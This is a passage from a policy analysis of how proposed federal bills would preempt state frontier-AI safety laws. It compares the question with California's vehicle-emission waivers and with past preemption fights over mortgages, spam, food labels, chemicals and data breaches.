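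Section 9 covers obligations "with respect to" its three subjects, and the Supreme Court has read that phrase as limiting what a law preempts. In *Dan's City Used Cars v. Pelkey* (2013), a man sued a towing company for disposing of his car. Federal law preempted certain state rules on trucking companies "with respect to the transportation of property". The justices unanimously let him sue because his complaint concerned what happened to the car after the towing had ended. By the same reasoning, section 9 would cover a state rule only if the rule concerned the disclosure, audit or report itself. Merely affecting an auditor or a safety report would not be enough.

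States also cannot escape a preemption clause by relabeling their rules. The Federal Meat Inspection Act bars states from adding to federal requirements for slaughterhouse operations. California forbade slaughterhouses to process pigs that could not walk, some of which federal inspectors might have cleared, and banned the sale of their meat. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the state argued that it was only deciding which animals could become food. The Supreme Court unanimously struck down both rules as applied to federally inspected slaughterhouses. It held that the sales ban was another way of regulating their operations.

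Illinois therefore could not save its audit rule by rewriting it as a ban on selling unaudited models. Section 9 is almost explicit about this, because its audit subject includes certifications and approvals that a state requires for release.

### Lawsuits by injured people

If a criminal used a model to make a toxin and the survivors sued the developer for negligence, they would rely on common law, which judges develop through their decisions. The June draft expressly preserved common law remedies, according to the section-by-section summary from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. The FRONTIER Act does not mention common law, but its savings clause should cover the suit because negligence is a generally applicable rule that does not target AI developers.

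Developers could still use the omission to argue that Section 9 preempts tort claims. The section covers any "other requirement" that a state imposes, and in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the Supreme Court read "requirements" in a medical device statute to include common-law duties. The most vulnerable claim would be that the developer should have warned the public about a catastrophic risk, since a duty to warn resembles a duty to disclose.

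Even when a federal law expressly preserves common law liability, federal law can still block a lawsuit. Alexis Geier was badly hurt when the 1987 Honda she was driving hit a tree, and she argued that the car should have had an airbag. Federal law said that meeting a safety standard did not exempt a carmaker from common law liability. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Court still rejected her claim, 5 to 4. The Transportation Department had deliberately let carmakers choose among airbags and other restraints while it phased in the technology, and a jury verdict requiring airbags would have removed that choice.

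By contrast, in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court voted 6 to 3 to uphold a verdict for Diana Levine, a musician who lost part of an arm after a clinic injected her with an anti-nausea drug. She argued that the label should have warned more strongly against the injection method used, and the manufacturer replied that federal regulators had approved the label. The Court ruled for Levine because the company could have strengthened the warning without waiting for approval. It also found that Congress had long regarded such lawsuits as a useful addition to drug regulation.

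A suit over a frontier model would usually look more like Levine's. The federal bills set minimum duties, and nothing in them would stop a developer from adding safeguards. A developer would have a stronger *Geier* defense if the Commerce Department had deliberately let developers choose among several safeguards, perhaps to learn which worked best, and the plaintiffs argued that the developer had to use a particular one. The developer could also point out that a licensed organization had found its safeguards acceptable. That finding would be useful evidence for a jury, but it would not be a federal ban on doing more.

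The survivors would have much less chance of winning a suit against the verification organization itself. Both House bills would protect licensed verification organizations from suits over catastrophic harm unless willful misconduct caused death or serious injury, which plaintiffs would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence in federal court. An organization that followed the federal rules could not be found to have committed willful misconduct. This protection might attract more firms to the work, but it would remove the liability that Bullock expected to be the main restraint on rubber-stamp auditors, so federal licensing would have to restrain them instead.

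### Six state rules under each text

The table assumes that Congress passes one of these bills in 2027, except for the moratorium, which it treats as passed in 2025. The framework and whistleblower rules are California's, the incident deadline is New York's, and the audit is Illinois's. The last row is a hypothetical 2027 state law that forbids releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Each entry is a judgment about how a court would probably rule.

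| State rule | 2025 moratorium | Blackburn draft | Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act, section 9 | A floor, as in Trahan's revision or the SAFE AI outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Falls | Uncertain | Falls | Uncertain; depends on "new" | Survives where stricter; uncertain where equal |
| 72-hour incident report | Falls | Uncertain | Falls for unreleased models; uncertain for released ones | Uncertain; depends on "new" | Survives if the federal deadline is longer; uncertain if equal |
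| Annual audit | Falls | Uncertain | Falls | Uncertain, and at greater risk because it starts in 2028 | Survives where stricter; uncertain where equal |
| Whistleblower protection | Uncertain | Probably survives | Uncertain | Survives | Probably survives |
| Negligence suit against a developer | Survives | Survives | Survives | Probably survives | Probably survives |
| 2027 ban on releasing an unsafe model | Falls, unless the penalty is criminal | Uncertain | Probably falls for three years | Uncertain | Probably survives |

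State whistleblower protections are likely to survive preemption because they regulate how a company treats its staff. Section 9 covers disclosures "by a developer", which would not include an engineer's report to the attorney general. The effect of the moratorium and the June draft is less clear, because a court might treat a law that protects only frontier developers' employees as AI regulation. ARI criticized the July bill for having no federal whistleblower section, an omission that would matter most in states without a whistleblower law of their own.

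The release ban is the hardest entry. The June draft defined development to include deciding whether a model was safe enough to deploy, so a state that controlled that decision would be regulating development. The state could reply that the sponsors' summary preserved laws on deployment, but the bill's definition is more specific than the summary and would probably prevail.

A ban would not require a disclosure, an audit or an incident report, so it would fall outside all three subjects in section 9 as long as the state did not make release conditional on outside approval. Developers would cite the savings clause, which lets states regulate companies that use AI, provided that the states impose no substantive obligations on developers concerning a model's release. But that proviso only limits an exception to preemption and does not by itself forbid states from imposing such obligations.

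Their better argument would be that a state ban conflicts with the federal emergency power. The FRONTIER Act allows suspensions only for imminent catastrophic risk, gives the developer a hearing and makes each order expire. A permanent state ban based on a merely unreasonable risk could upset that balance, much as a verdict requiring airbags would have upset the Transportation Department's plan in *Geier*. The state would answer that the bill makes the emergency procedure exclusive only for federal officials, and that Congress could have included the states in the same sentence if it had wanted to bind them too.

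## What California's car-emission waivers show

Congress can also bar state rules but let a state ask for permission to enforce its own. It has regulated pollution from new cars this way since 1967, and only California may ask. For four decades, California received nearly every waiver it requested. Since then, successive presidential administrations have granted and withdrawn its permission to limit greenhouse gases, and in 2025 Congress revoked three waivers.

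### The bargain of 1967 and 1977

Smog in Los Angeles led California to set the country's first tailpipe limits, which applied to 1966 models. As other states began to consider their own limits, carmakers that had resisted federal regulation came to prefer it to a different standard in each state. Congress responded with what is now section 209 of the Clean Air Act, which bars states from setting emission standards for new vehicles.

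Early discussions in Congress favored preempting all fifty states, but California's delegation negotiated an exception, according to the Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025). Supporters of the exception argued that California had worse air pollution than anywhere else and had pioneered the regulation of cars. Representative John Moss of California told the House that the state offered "a unique laboratory" for pollution controls that the whole country could later use.

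The act does not leave the decision to federal discretion. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must grant a waiver unless the agency makes one of three findings:

1. California acted arbitrarily when it decided that its standards, taken together, protect public health and welfare at least as well as the federal ones.
2. California does not need its own standards "to meet compelling and extraordinary conditions".
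3. California's standards are inconsistent with the part of the act that governs federal standards. In practice, the EPA asks whether carmakers have enough time to develop the technology at a reasonable cost, and whether the same car can pass both the federal and the Californian tests.

Opponents of a waiver must prove that one of these findings applies. Only California can seek a waiver, because the act limits waivers to states that had adopted tailpipe standards before 30 March 1966.

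Congress made two important changes in 1977. One was to have California's standards judged together. The state wanted a very strict limit on nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, and carmakers could meet it more easily if California accepted a looser limit on carbon monoxide than the federal one. The original wording prevented this because it required standards stricter than the federal ones.

Congress also added section 177, which lets other states adopt California's standards. Many states were failing to meet national air-quality goals and needed a way to reduce pollution from cars. States that adopt the standards don't need the EPA's approval, but they must copy them exactly and give carmakers at least two years' notice. In 1990, Congress expressly forbade these states to take any action that would force carmakers to build a "third vehicle". A carmaker therefore faces at most two standards,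 however many states follow California.

### How greenhouse gases made waivers partisan

California has made more than 100 waiver requests since 1967, and the EPA has refused only one, by the Congressional Research Service's count. That refusal concerned greenhouse gases, which California began to regulate under a 2002 law. The table shows the history of the state's permission to regulate these gases, including through its later rules on electric cars.

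| Date | What happened | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| March 2008 | The EPA under President Bush refuses a waiver | Greenhouse gases spread evenly around the world, so they are not a Californian problem |
| 2009 | The EPA under President Obama grants it | California needs its own vehicle program as a whole |
| 2013 | The EPA grants a waiver for later models, up to 2025 | The same |
| 2019 | The EPA under President Trump withdraws the 2013 waiver for 2021 to 2025 models | California does not need these particular standards, and fuel-economy law preempts them |
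| March 2022 | The EPA under President Biden restores it | The 2019 withdrawal exceeded the agency's authority and misread the act |
| December 2024 | The EPA grants a waiver for rules that would end sales of new gasoline-only cars by 2035 | None of the three grounds for refusal applies |
| June 2025 | Congress and President Trump revoke that waiver and two for trucks | Congress treats the waivers as federal rules that it can repeal |

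The wording of the second finding did not change in these years, but the agencies disagreed about whether it referred to California's need for its whole vehicle program or for the particular rule it wanted to enforce. The state can easily show that it needs the program, because Los Angeles and the San Joaquin Valley still have some of the worst air in the country. It is much harder to show that it needs its own limit on a greenhouse gas, which warms other states just as much. In 2022, the EPA said California met even that test, citing record fires, extreme heat and water shortages.

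The 2019 withdrawal also relied on a separate 1975 law that preempts state rules "related to" fuel economy, since a car's carbon dioxide emissions depend mostly on how much fuel it burns. Federal district courts in Vermont and California had rejected the argument that this law overrode California's greenhouse gas standards, but those decisions did not bind other courts. A waiver from one federal law may therefore be of little use if another law preempts the same rule.

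When the EPA withdrew the waiver, the 14 states and the District of Columbia that had adopted the greenhouse gas standards also lost the power to enforce them.

The most productive period came after the 2009 waiver, when the federal government, California and the carmakers struck a deal. Federal agencies wrote national greenhouse gas standards, California agreed to accept any car that met them, and the carmakers dropped their lawsuits. Carmakers could then meet both federal and California requirements with one fleet. The arrangement lasted until the next administration decided the national standards were too strict. SB 53 similarly provides for accepting an equivalent federal reporting standard.

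Ohio and other states also went to court, arguing that Congress could not give California a power it denied to them. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected this claim, holding that Congress may treat states differently when it regulates interstate commerce. The Supreme Court declined to hear the states' appeal.

The Supreme Court did hear an appeal by fuel producers in the same litigation. The lower court had thrown out their claims because they had not shown that carmakers would sell more gasoline cars without the waiver. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), the justices ruled 7 to 2 that the producers could sue, because rules meant to reduce gasoline use predictably hurt the companies that sell it. The Court did not decide whether the waiver was lawful, but its ruling means that companies a state does not regulate may be able to challenge the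 state's waiver if it reduces their sales.

### How Congress revoked three waivers

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress repeal a federal agency's rule with a simple majority in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes. After a repeal, the agency may not issue substantially the same rule again unless Congress passes a new law allowing it. The act applies to rules, which set policy for a broad class of people, but not to orders, which decide a particular case. A speed limit is like a rule, and a decision on one person's driving license is like an order.

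For decades, the EPA treated waivers as orders and did not send them to Congress. In February 2025, the new administration sent three of them. Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, repeated its earlier opinion that a waiver is an order, and the Senate's parliamentarian reportedly agreed. The House still voted to revoke the waivers, and 35 Democrats supported revoking the one for electric cars. Senate Republicans did the same in May, and President Trump signed the resolutions on 12 June. California and ten other states sued the same day.

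The EPA sent four more waivers to Congress in June 2026. Guillén (2026) reported in *EPA sends more California waivers to the GOP buzzsaw* that repealing them would have left carmakers with no federal or state limits on greenhouse gases from tailpipes. Shepardson (2026) reported in *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules* that one of the four dated from 2009. If the maneuver worked, a simple majority in Congress could repeal any waiver, however old.

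California sued again, this time before Congress had voted. At a hearing in August, Judge Beryl Howell worried that agencies could "willy-nilly" decide what counts as a rule, but she also questioned whether she could hear the case (Guillén (2026), *Judge mulls California challenge to Trump’s air waiver rollback*). On 2 September, she ordered the EPA to do what it could to restore the earlier situation. She accused the agency of "gamesmanship" and "mind-numbing word calisthenics" (the latter quoted in Mindock (2026), *A federal judge just suggested that EPA’s Zeldin may have misled Congress*). Nine days later, she ruled that the EPA had also acted improperly when it sent Congress California's rules on ocean-going ships and harbor craft.

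The administration appealed on 15 September (Shepardson, 2026, *Trump administration appeals ruling blocking EPA from sending California auto emissions rules*). In early November, Senate Majority Leader John Thune and other senior Republicans asked the appeals court to overturn the September ruling, arguing that Howell had interfered with Congress's internal rules and ignored a limit in the statute. The statutory argument is serious, because the Congressional Review Act bars courts from reviewing actions taken under it. By then, the Senate had effectively run out of time to repeal the four waivers, according to Shepardson (2026), in *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling*. The incoming Democratic majorities are unlikely to try again.

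California's suit over the 2025 resolutions was still pending in November, and it looks harder to win. Howell's order restrained an agency, whereas the resolutions are laws, passed by both chambers and signed by the president. Congress could have revoked the waivers with an ordinary statute. California has to persuade a court to set aside a law because the Senate used the wrong procedure to pass it, and courts rarely intervene in the Senate's procedures.

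### What the waivers achieved

Several controls that California adopted early later became national:

- **Tailpipe limits.** The federal government adopted limits for 1968 models that were much like the ones California had applied to 1966 models.
- **Three-way catalytic converters.** Volvo introduced these on 1977 models in California to meet the state's strict limits. They became common nationwide around 1981, when federal limits tightened.
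- **Onboard diagnostics.** California required cars to monitor their own emission controls from the 1988 model year. Federal rules required a more advanced version nationwide by 1996.
- **Greenhouse gas limits.** California adopted them in 2004, and national limits began with 2012 models.

A National Academies committee reviewed this record in 2006 and concluded that California had served as the laboratory Congress intended. It is hard to say how much cleaner this made American cars, because in 1970 Congress itself ordered cuts of about 90 percent in the main pollutants. Carmakers would probably have needed catalytic converters even if California had never received a waiver. The state's clearest contribution was to show, before the whole country had to adopt a control, that it worked on cars people were buying.

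California also made mistakes. In 1990, it required that 2 percent of the cars large carmakers sold there in 1998 be emission-free. Batteries were not good enough, and the state dropped the early targets in 1996. A national mandate would have affected far more buyers and been harder to correct. This is probably the best evidence for the claim that letting one state try a rule first is safer.

California's influence depends partly on how many states copy it. Seventeen states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of its vehicle standards by 2025. Together with California, they accounted for 39.7 percent of new car and light truck registrations and 25.4 percent of heavy vehicles. These figures overstate the reach of any single rule, since many of these states adopted only some of the standards.

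### The carmakers that kept to stricter limits

In July 2019, as the first Trump administration prepared to weaken the national standards, Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW reached a voluntary agreement with California. Volvo joined them, and the five companies signed binding contracts in August 2020. They promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions from the new cars they sold nationwide by about 3.7 percent a year through model year 2026. The weakened federal standards required cuts of about 1.5 percent a year.

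The Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation into the agreement but closed the investigation in early 2020 without taking action. General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler sided with the administration in court. The contracts therefore preserved some of the protection the federal government was removing, but only at companies that chose to sign.

The companies had practical reasons to sign. It takes years to design a car, and a later president could restore the waiver, as President Biden did. A company that built to the weaker federal standard might have had to meet California's stricter one within a few years.

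Companies may try to leave an agreement with a state once the state is unlikely to regain its regulatory authority. In 2023, the main truck manufacturers promised to follow California's truck rules even if the state lost its authority to impose them. Congress later made it very difficult for any future EPA to restore the truck waivers. Two months after the 2025 resolutions became law, four of the manufacturers sued to escape the agreement, and the Justice Department supported them.

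Frontier developers might sign similar contracts if Congress displaced the state laws. A contract could stop them from quietly weakening their safety frameworks. They would probably be more willing to sign if they expected the state rules to return, so a three-year bar on state law, like the one in the June House draft, would give them more reason to sign than permanent preemption would. A developer that later wanted to get out of its contract could argue, as the truck makers did, that the contract was an attempt to enforce a preempted rule.

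### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

For years, carmakers sold one version of many cars in California and another in the rest of the country, so a driver in Ohio did not have to pay for California's rules. An AI developer, by contrast, normally serves one model to everybody.

This difference matters little for current frontier laws, which leave the model itself unchanged. But if a state got a waiver to ban a model's release, it could in practice delay the model nationwide, which the Clean Air Act never let California do with cars.

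Like a federal floor, a waiver system would also require someone to compare state and federal AI rules, which is harder than comparing grams of pollution per mile. That difficulty would give officials more room to call a state law they disliked unprotective, or to approve a useless one they liked.

The local-need requirement would cause even more trouble. An engineered virus released in California would also threaten people in Ohio, so an AI catastrophe resembles climate change more than Los Angeles smog. If Congress copied the Clean Air Act's wording, a hostile administration could refuse every AI waiver with the argument the EPA used in 2008. California could answer that many frontier developers have their headquarters and staff there. This suggests that the state is well placed to enforce a rule, but it doesn't prove that its residents face a special danger.

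Finally, waivers are slow. California requested permission for its rule on nitrogen oxides from heavy trucks in January 2022, and the EPA (2024) granted it on 18 December 2024, almost three years later. The request for the 2035 car rules took nearly 19 months, even under a sympathetic administration. California withdrew its request for a rule on truck fleets a week before President Trump returned to office, after waiting 14 months without a decision. Carmakers can tolerate such delays because they plan models years ahead, but frontier developers release new models several times a year, so a state rule could be out of date before anyone was allowed to enforce it.

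### How an AI waiver might work

Congress would first set federal duties for frontier developers and bar states from adding to them. It would then decide which states could apply for a waiver. A cutoff date modeled on the one in the Clean Air Act, such as 1 January 2027, would make California, New York and Illinois eligible. Other states could copy an approved law word for word. But the three eligible states could produce three different sets of rules on top of the federal one. To limit the total to one federal set and one state set, Congress would have to choose a single eligible state, most likely California. Illinois could then keep its annual audit only if the federal government or California also required one.

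*Ohio v. EPA* suggests that Congress may favor particular states in this way, but the Supreme Court has not decided the question. Letting any state apply would avoid the problem but leave developers less certain about how many rules they might face.

The findings would need to suit AI. A statute could require the federal agency to grant a waiver unless it showed that:

1. the state had no reasonable basis for concluding that its rules, taken together, protect the public at least as well as the federal ones;
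2. a developer could not comply with both sets of rules using the same model, or did not have enough time to do so; or
3. the state's rule would expose classified information or interfere with a specific federal security order.

Suppose Illinois wanted quarterly audits and federal law required annual ones. The agency would have to grant the waiver, because the extra audits would plausibly give more protection, the model would not have to change, and auditors could redact secrets.

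A New York ban on unreasonably risky releases would be harder to judge. A developer could obey both federal law and the ban by keeping its model off the market, but it would be unlikely to agree that this counts as complying "using the same model". California's 2035 rule raised the same problem, because opponents attacked it as a ban on gasoline cars rather than a limit on their emissions. Congress should say in the statute whether a state can receive a waiver for a rule that blocks a model's release. If it doesn't, the agency and the courts will have to decide after a state has applied.

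The Commerce Department would be the obvious agency to decide, with technical advice from CAISI, but a hostile administration could misuse that power as easily as it could under a floor. An independent commission might be less partisan, and Congress could also send disputed applications straight to a court. What happens while a state waits matters more than who decides. Under the Clean Air Act, California cannot enforce a new standard until the EPA acts, so the EPA can block a standard by ignoring the application. An AI statute could approve an application automatically after, say, 90 days without a decision. It could also leave SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 in force until the agency had ruled on them.

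### How it could be undone

A new president could try to withdraw a waiver, as happened in 2019. The Clean Air Act does not specify whether the EPA may do this, and the agency has taken both positions. An AI statute could limit withdrawals to cases where the state has substantially changed its law or new evidence shows that developers cannot comply.

Congress could also exempt AI waivers from the Congressional Review Act with a one-sentence provision. A later Congress could still repeal a waiver or the entire system, but that would normally require 60 votes in the Senate.

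Lawsuits are another risk. After *Diamond*, a company that sells chips or cloud computing to AI developers might challenge a waiver by claiming that the state's rule reduced its sales. It would have a weak case against a reporting duty, which hardly affects purchases of computing power, and a much stronger one against a ban on releases. The statute should also say that a waiver protects a state rule from other federal laws on the same subject, so that opponents could not use export controls or telecommunications law against it, as they tried to use fuel-economy law against California's rules.

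The federal government might suspend or repeal its own rules. Section 209 does not say that states regain their power if the EPA repeals its limits, so repealing the four waivers in 2026 could have left tailpipe greenhouse gases unregulated. An AI statute could restore state authority automatically if the Commerce Department suspended or repealed the federal duties.

With all these protections, a waiver could be a reasonable compromise. It would limit the number of different regimes developers face, which a floor does not do, and at least one state could keep strengthening its rules. A floor would still be safer for the states, because their laws would not need advance approval. A waiver copied directly from the Clean Air Act would be much worse for them. SB 53 would become unenforceable when the federal law took effect, and the administration could keep it that way by not answering California's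 application.

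## What happened to protections in other preemption fights

Congress has rarely offered states a waiver like California's. In most preemption fights, federal law has displaced some or all of the state rules. Four of these fights, over mortgages, commercial email, food labels and chemicals, had quite different outcomes. Data breach notification is a useful comparison because Congress never passed a general law on it, and every state eventually did.

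### Mortgage lending

North Carolina passed the first state law against predatory lending in 1999. *The Preemption Effect* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2010) counts 20 states and the District of Columbia with strong laws by the end of 2006. The laws restricted practices such as charging penalties for early repayment, requiring large final payments and lending without checking that the borrower could repay. A 1994 federal law had similar restrictions, but only for loans so expensive that almost no lender made them.

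In February 2004, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Treasury bureau that supervises national banks, exempted those banks and their subsidiaries from most state mortgage laws. Congress did not vote on the change. The OCC adopted no comparable rules and relied on bank examinations and non-binding guidance. Two of the largest state-chartered banks, JPMorgan Chase and HSBC, switched to national charters that year. In states with strong laws, lenders exempt from state law made 16 percent of high-cost loans in 2004 and 46 percent in 2007.

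The Supreme Court at first extended the exemption. Michigan required mortgage lenders to register and submit to state inspections, and Wachovia's mortgage company, a state-chartered subsidiary of a national bank, objected. In *Watters v. Wachovia* (2007), the Court ruled 5 to 3 that the subsidiary was as free of state supervision as its parent. Two years later, the Court restored some state power. New York's attorney general had asked several national banks for lending data to check whether they were breaking the state's fair lending laws. In *Cuomo v. Clearing House* (2009), the Court held 5 to 4 that a state may not inspect a national bank's books at will but may sue the bank for breaking a state law that still applies. The ruling let states enforce those laws alongside the OCC but did not revive any law the OCC had displaced.

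After the housing market collapsed, Congress reversed *Watters* in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and told the OCC to judge state consumer laws case by case, on substantial evidence. The act also required lenders nationwide to check that borrowers could repay, a duty that took effect in January 2014. Homeowners in states with strong laws therefore waited ten years for a binding federal replacement.

Even then, the OCC gave up little. In 2011, it deleted the broadest phrase from its 2004 rule but said it had found no earlier decision that depended only on that phrase, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Banking Law*. The Treasury Department's general counsel had objected that the OCC's proposal was inconsistent with the new act. The dispute has continued, and in May 2026 the OCC's *Preemption Determination on State Interest-on-Escrow Laws* (2026) declared that federal law preempts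 a New York law on interest on money homeowners set aside for taxes and insurance, along with 13 similar laws elsewhere.

### What the exemption did to loans

Lending standards were falling everywhere after 2004, so simply comparing loans made before and after the exemption would overstate its effect. Ding and colleagues instead used independent mortgage companies, which still had to obey state law, as a benchmark for national banks. They compared the two groups before and after February 2004, in states with and without strong laws. Their sample held about 1.1 million risky mortgages made from 2002 to 2006 and sold to private investors. They counted a loan as in default if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind between December 2006 and December 2008, and they adjusted for factors such as credit scores, house prices and unemployment.

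The clearest result was for homeowners who refinanced at a fixed rate. Before the exemption, the odds of default on a national bank's loan were 35 percent lower in a state with a strong law than in a state without one. Afterward, they were only 14 percent lower. Loans from independent companies in the same states also got worse, but by less. After accounting for that, the researchers attributed a 20 percent increase in the odds of default to the exemption. If 12 in every 100 of these borrowers would otherwise have defaulted, the exemption raised the number to about 14.

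The banks' products changed too. Before 2004, the odds that a national bank's fixed-rate refinancing had risky features were about two-thirds lower in the states with strong laws than elsewhere. In 2005 and 2006, they were only about 50 percent lower, which suggests that the state laws had been restraining the banks.

The effect did not appear for all loans. For adjustable-rate refinancings, the study estimated it at about 1 percent for loans made in 2004 and zero for later ones. The study found no harm in home-purchase loans, but many state laws were weaker on those, so there was less protection to lose. But adjustable-rate loans did far more damage in the crisis. About 26 percent of adjustable-rate refinancings in the sample went seriously delinquent, compared with 12 percent of fixed-rate ones.

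The published version of the study, *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2012), reports that the results were most robust for adjustable-rate refinancing, where the earlier version had found almost nothing. Both versions find that the exemption made some refinanced loans riskier, but they differ on which ones, and that is a good reason not to rely on the 20 percent figure.

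Using competitors as the benchmark may also have hidden some of the harm. *Partial Deregulation and Competition* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2015) found that national banks made more loans with early-repayment penalties after the exemption. In counties where those banks were strong, their competitors responded with other risky terms, such as interest-only payments, that state laws had not restricted. If the exempt banks drew their competitors into riskier lending, the comparison would not count that added risk as an effect of the exemption.

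The evidence supports the conclusion that removing state rules without replacing them made some borrowers more likely to default, but it does not prove that preemption caused the financial crisis. Defenders of the OCC point out that national banks and their subsidiaries made only a small share of subprime loans, and lending standards also collapsed in states that had no strong law to displace.

### Commercial email

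In 2003, California's legislature found that spam made up roughly 40 percent of American email. Since 1998, the state had required senders to label advertisements and offer a way to unsubscribe, according to FindLaw's *California’s New Aggressive Anti-Spam Law*. Starting on 1 January 2004, a new law, Senate Bill 186, banned commercial email to or from a California address unless the recipient had consented or already did business with the sender. Recipients could sue for $1,000 per message.

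*Spam Gets Canned* (Archie, 2003) described how marketers lobbied Congress to act before that deadline. President Bush signed the CAN-SPAM Act on 16 December, twelve weeks after California's governor signed the state law. The federal act took effect on the day the California law would have. It let companies email anyone until the recipient told them to stop, and then gave them ten business days to comply. The FTC, state attorneys general and internet providers could sue violators, but ordinary recipients could not.

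The CAN-SPAM Act displaced anti-spam statutes in 36 states, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *President Bush Signs CAN-SPAM Act Into Law* (2003). In *New Federal Anti-Spam Law Sets Nationwide Standards for Commercial Email Messages* (2004), Appelman called the act "a toothless tiger" that left spam victims without meaningful remedies. By the end of the decade, security companies estimated that spam made up more than 80 percent of email.

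Preemption does not explain most of that increase. Much of the spam came from criminals who ran networks of hijacked computers, often abroad. They ignored the federal law and would have ignored California's too. The European Union adopted a consent rule at about the same time and saw a similar surge in spam. Californians mainly lost control over email from legitimate companies, which would probably have obeyed a consent rule.

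The act's preemption clause, quoted in CompliancePoint's *Beyond CAN-SPAM*, does spare state laws to the extent that they prohibit "falsity or deception" in commercial email. California rewrote its law in 2004 to target deceptive messages and kept recipients' right to sue. Courts later disagreed about how serious a falsehood had to be to qualify, but the exception still matters. In 2025, Washington's supreme court held that the state's ban on misleading subject lines covers false claims about how long a sale will last. Under a similar clause in an AI statute, a state could still punish a developer for lying about its safety plan but could not require the developer to have one.

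### Genetically engineered food

Vermont was the first state to require labels on genetically engineered food without waiting for other states to join. From 1 July 2016, food companies had to print on the package that a product was made with genetic engineering. The state had only about 625,000 people, but separate packages for Vermont would have been expensive, and General Mills and several other large companies announced they would label their products nationwide.

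President Obama signed a federal law on 29 July that ended Vermont's rule after four weeks. It barred states from requiring their own labels and directed the Department of Agriculture to write a national standard. The department finished its rule in December 2018 but did not make compliance mandatory until January 2022. No government required a label for almost five and a half years, though some companies kept theirs voluntarily.

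The national rule was weaker. Perkins Coie's *Ninth Circuit Issues Significant Ruling on Bioengineered Food Disclosure Standard* explains that companies had to use the unfamiliar word "bioengineered". They could replace the words with a code for shoppers to scan. Sugar and oil from engineered crops needed no label if tests could not detect modified genetic material in them. The department could audit a company and publish the results, but could not fine it.

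On 31 October 2025, the Ninth Circuit rejected the exemption for highly refined foods, according to Covington's *Ninth Circuit Invalidates USDA’s Exemption for Highly Refined Foods* (2025). It reasoned that a food can contain modified material that a test fails to detect. The court also told a lower court to strike down the options to use scannable codes and text messages. The old rule stays in force until the lower court acts and the USDA writes a new one, according to Haynes Boone's *USDA’s Bioengineered Disclosure Rule Faces Changes* (2025). More than nine years after Congress displaced Vermont's law, the federal government was still deciding which foods needed labels and what those labels had to include.

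Shoppers outside Vermont did gain a legal right to a disclosure that their own states had not required. There is no good evidence that anyone's health suffered while the labels were missing. The main loss was information, as it would be if Congress displaced the public reports that the frontier laws require.

### Industrial chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave the EPA power over industrial chemicals, but in forty years the agency issued only one final, enforceable rule restricting a chemical already on the market, according to Mondaq's *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished—and What Comes Next*. States began to regulate chemicals themselves. By 2016, industry wanted a predictable federal system, and environmental groups and unions wanted a stronger one, according to the Environmental Law Institute's *TSCA Legislative Action in 2026* (2026).

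The compromise strengthened the federal law and displaced state law one chemical at a time. The U.S. Code sets out how this works:

- **Before the EPA acts,** states may restrict a chemical as they like.
- **During a review,** they may not adopt new restrictions on a high-priority chemical, but may enforce the ones they have. This pause ends when the EPA finishes its evaluation or misses the legal deadline for finishing, whichever comes first.
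- **After a final decision,** a state restriction gives way if the EPA has found the chemical safe or its own restriction has taken effect. Even then, states lose power only over the hazards and uses that the EPA considered.

A state can also apply for permission to act during the pause. The EPA must grant the application if it meets the legal conditions, and approval is automatic if the agency does not decide within 110 days. California had no such protection when it waited years for permission to regulate truck emissions.

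Congress also let states keep enforcing restrictions on particular chemicals that they adopted before 22 April 2016. States can also take new action under any state law that was in force on 31 August 2003. This exception protects California's Proposition 65, which requires warnings about chemicals that cause cancer or birth defects, and a Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals. K&L Gates' *The Most Contentious Issue* (2016) calls these provisions a critical part of the deal. The act also preserves injury lawsuits, and state reporting duties that federal law doesn't already impose.

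The federal system has been slow. The EPA finalized its first five rules restricting chemicals under the new process in 2024, according to the website PolicyRisk. Companies or advocacy groups have challenged those rules in court, and the agency is rewriting some of them. In August 2020, the agency found that the solvent 1-bromopropane posed an unreasonable risk. It had two years to issue a final rule but had not done so by the end of June 2026, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026). A court had ordered it to complete ten more evaluations by the end of that year, and it had published full drafts of only three.

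Money is part of the problem. Fees from chemical companies can pay for up to a quarter of the program, and the EPA's power to collect them was due to lapse at the end of September. Bergeson (2026) reported in *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* that Congress extended that power in a temporary spending law. CAISI could face the same difficulty if Congress gave it duties toward AI developers without reliable funding.

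In the meantime, the statute returned power to the states, as intended. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Delays in EPA’s Chemical Risk Analyses Invite State Regulations* reported that the EPA had missed a key deadline, which left states free to regulate more than a dozen chemicals. Few had done so. A state that hasn't prepared a rule may not be ready to regulate when it regains the power, particularly on a technical subject.

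### Data breaches

California was also the first state to require companies to tell people when their personal data had been stolen. Its law took effect in July 2003. In early 2005, the data broker ChoicePoint disclosed that criminals had bought access to its records, and it initially notified only about 35,000 Californians. After officials in other states protested, it notified more than 100,000 people elsewhere. Other legislatures soon began copying California's law. In 2018, Alabama became the last state to pass one.

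Members of Congress repeatedly introduced national data breach notification bills, usually with a clause displacing state law, but Congress never passed one that covered all businesses. It did create notice rules for particular sectors, such as health care. The state laws differ on deadlines, on what counts as personal data and on whether a company must notify the attorney general. A company with customers in every state has to check all fifty laws after a breach, which takes money and lawyers' time. It can still comply with all of them, because each law mainly concerns notices to that state's residents.

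States also kept improving their laws. California, for example, extended its law to medical records in 2008 and online passwords in 2014. Congress would have blocked both additions if, in 2005, it had made California's original version the most that any state could require.

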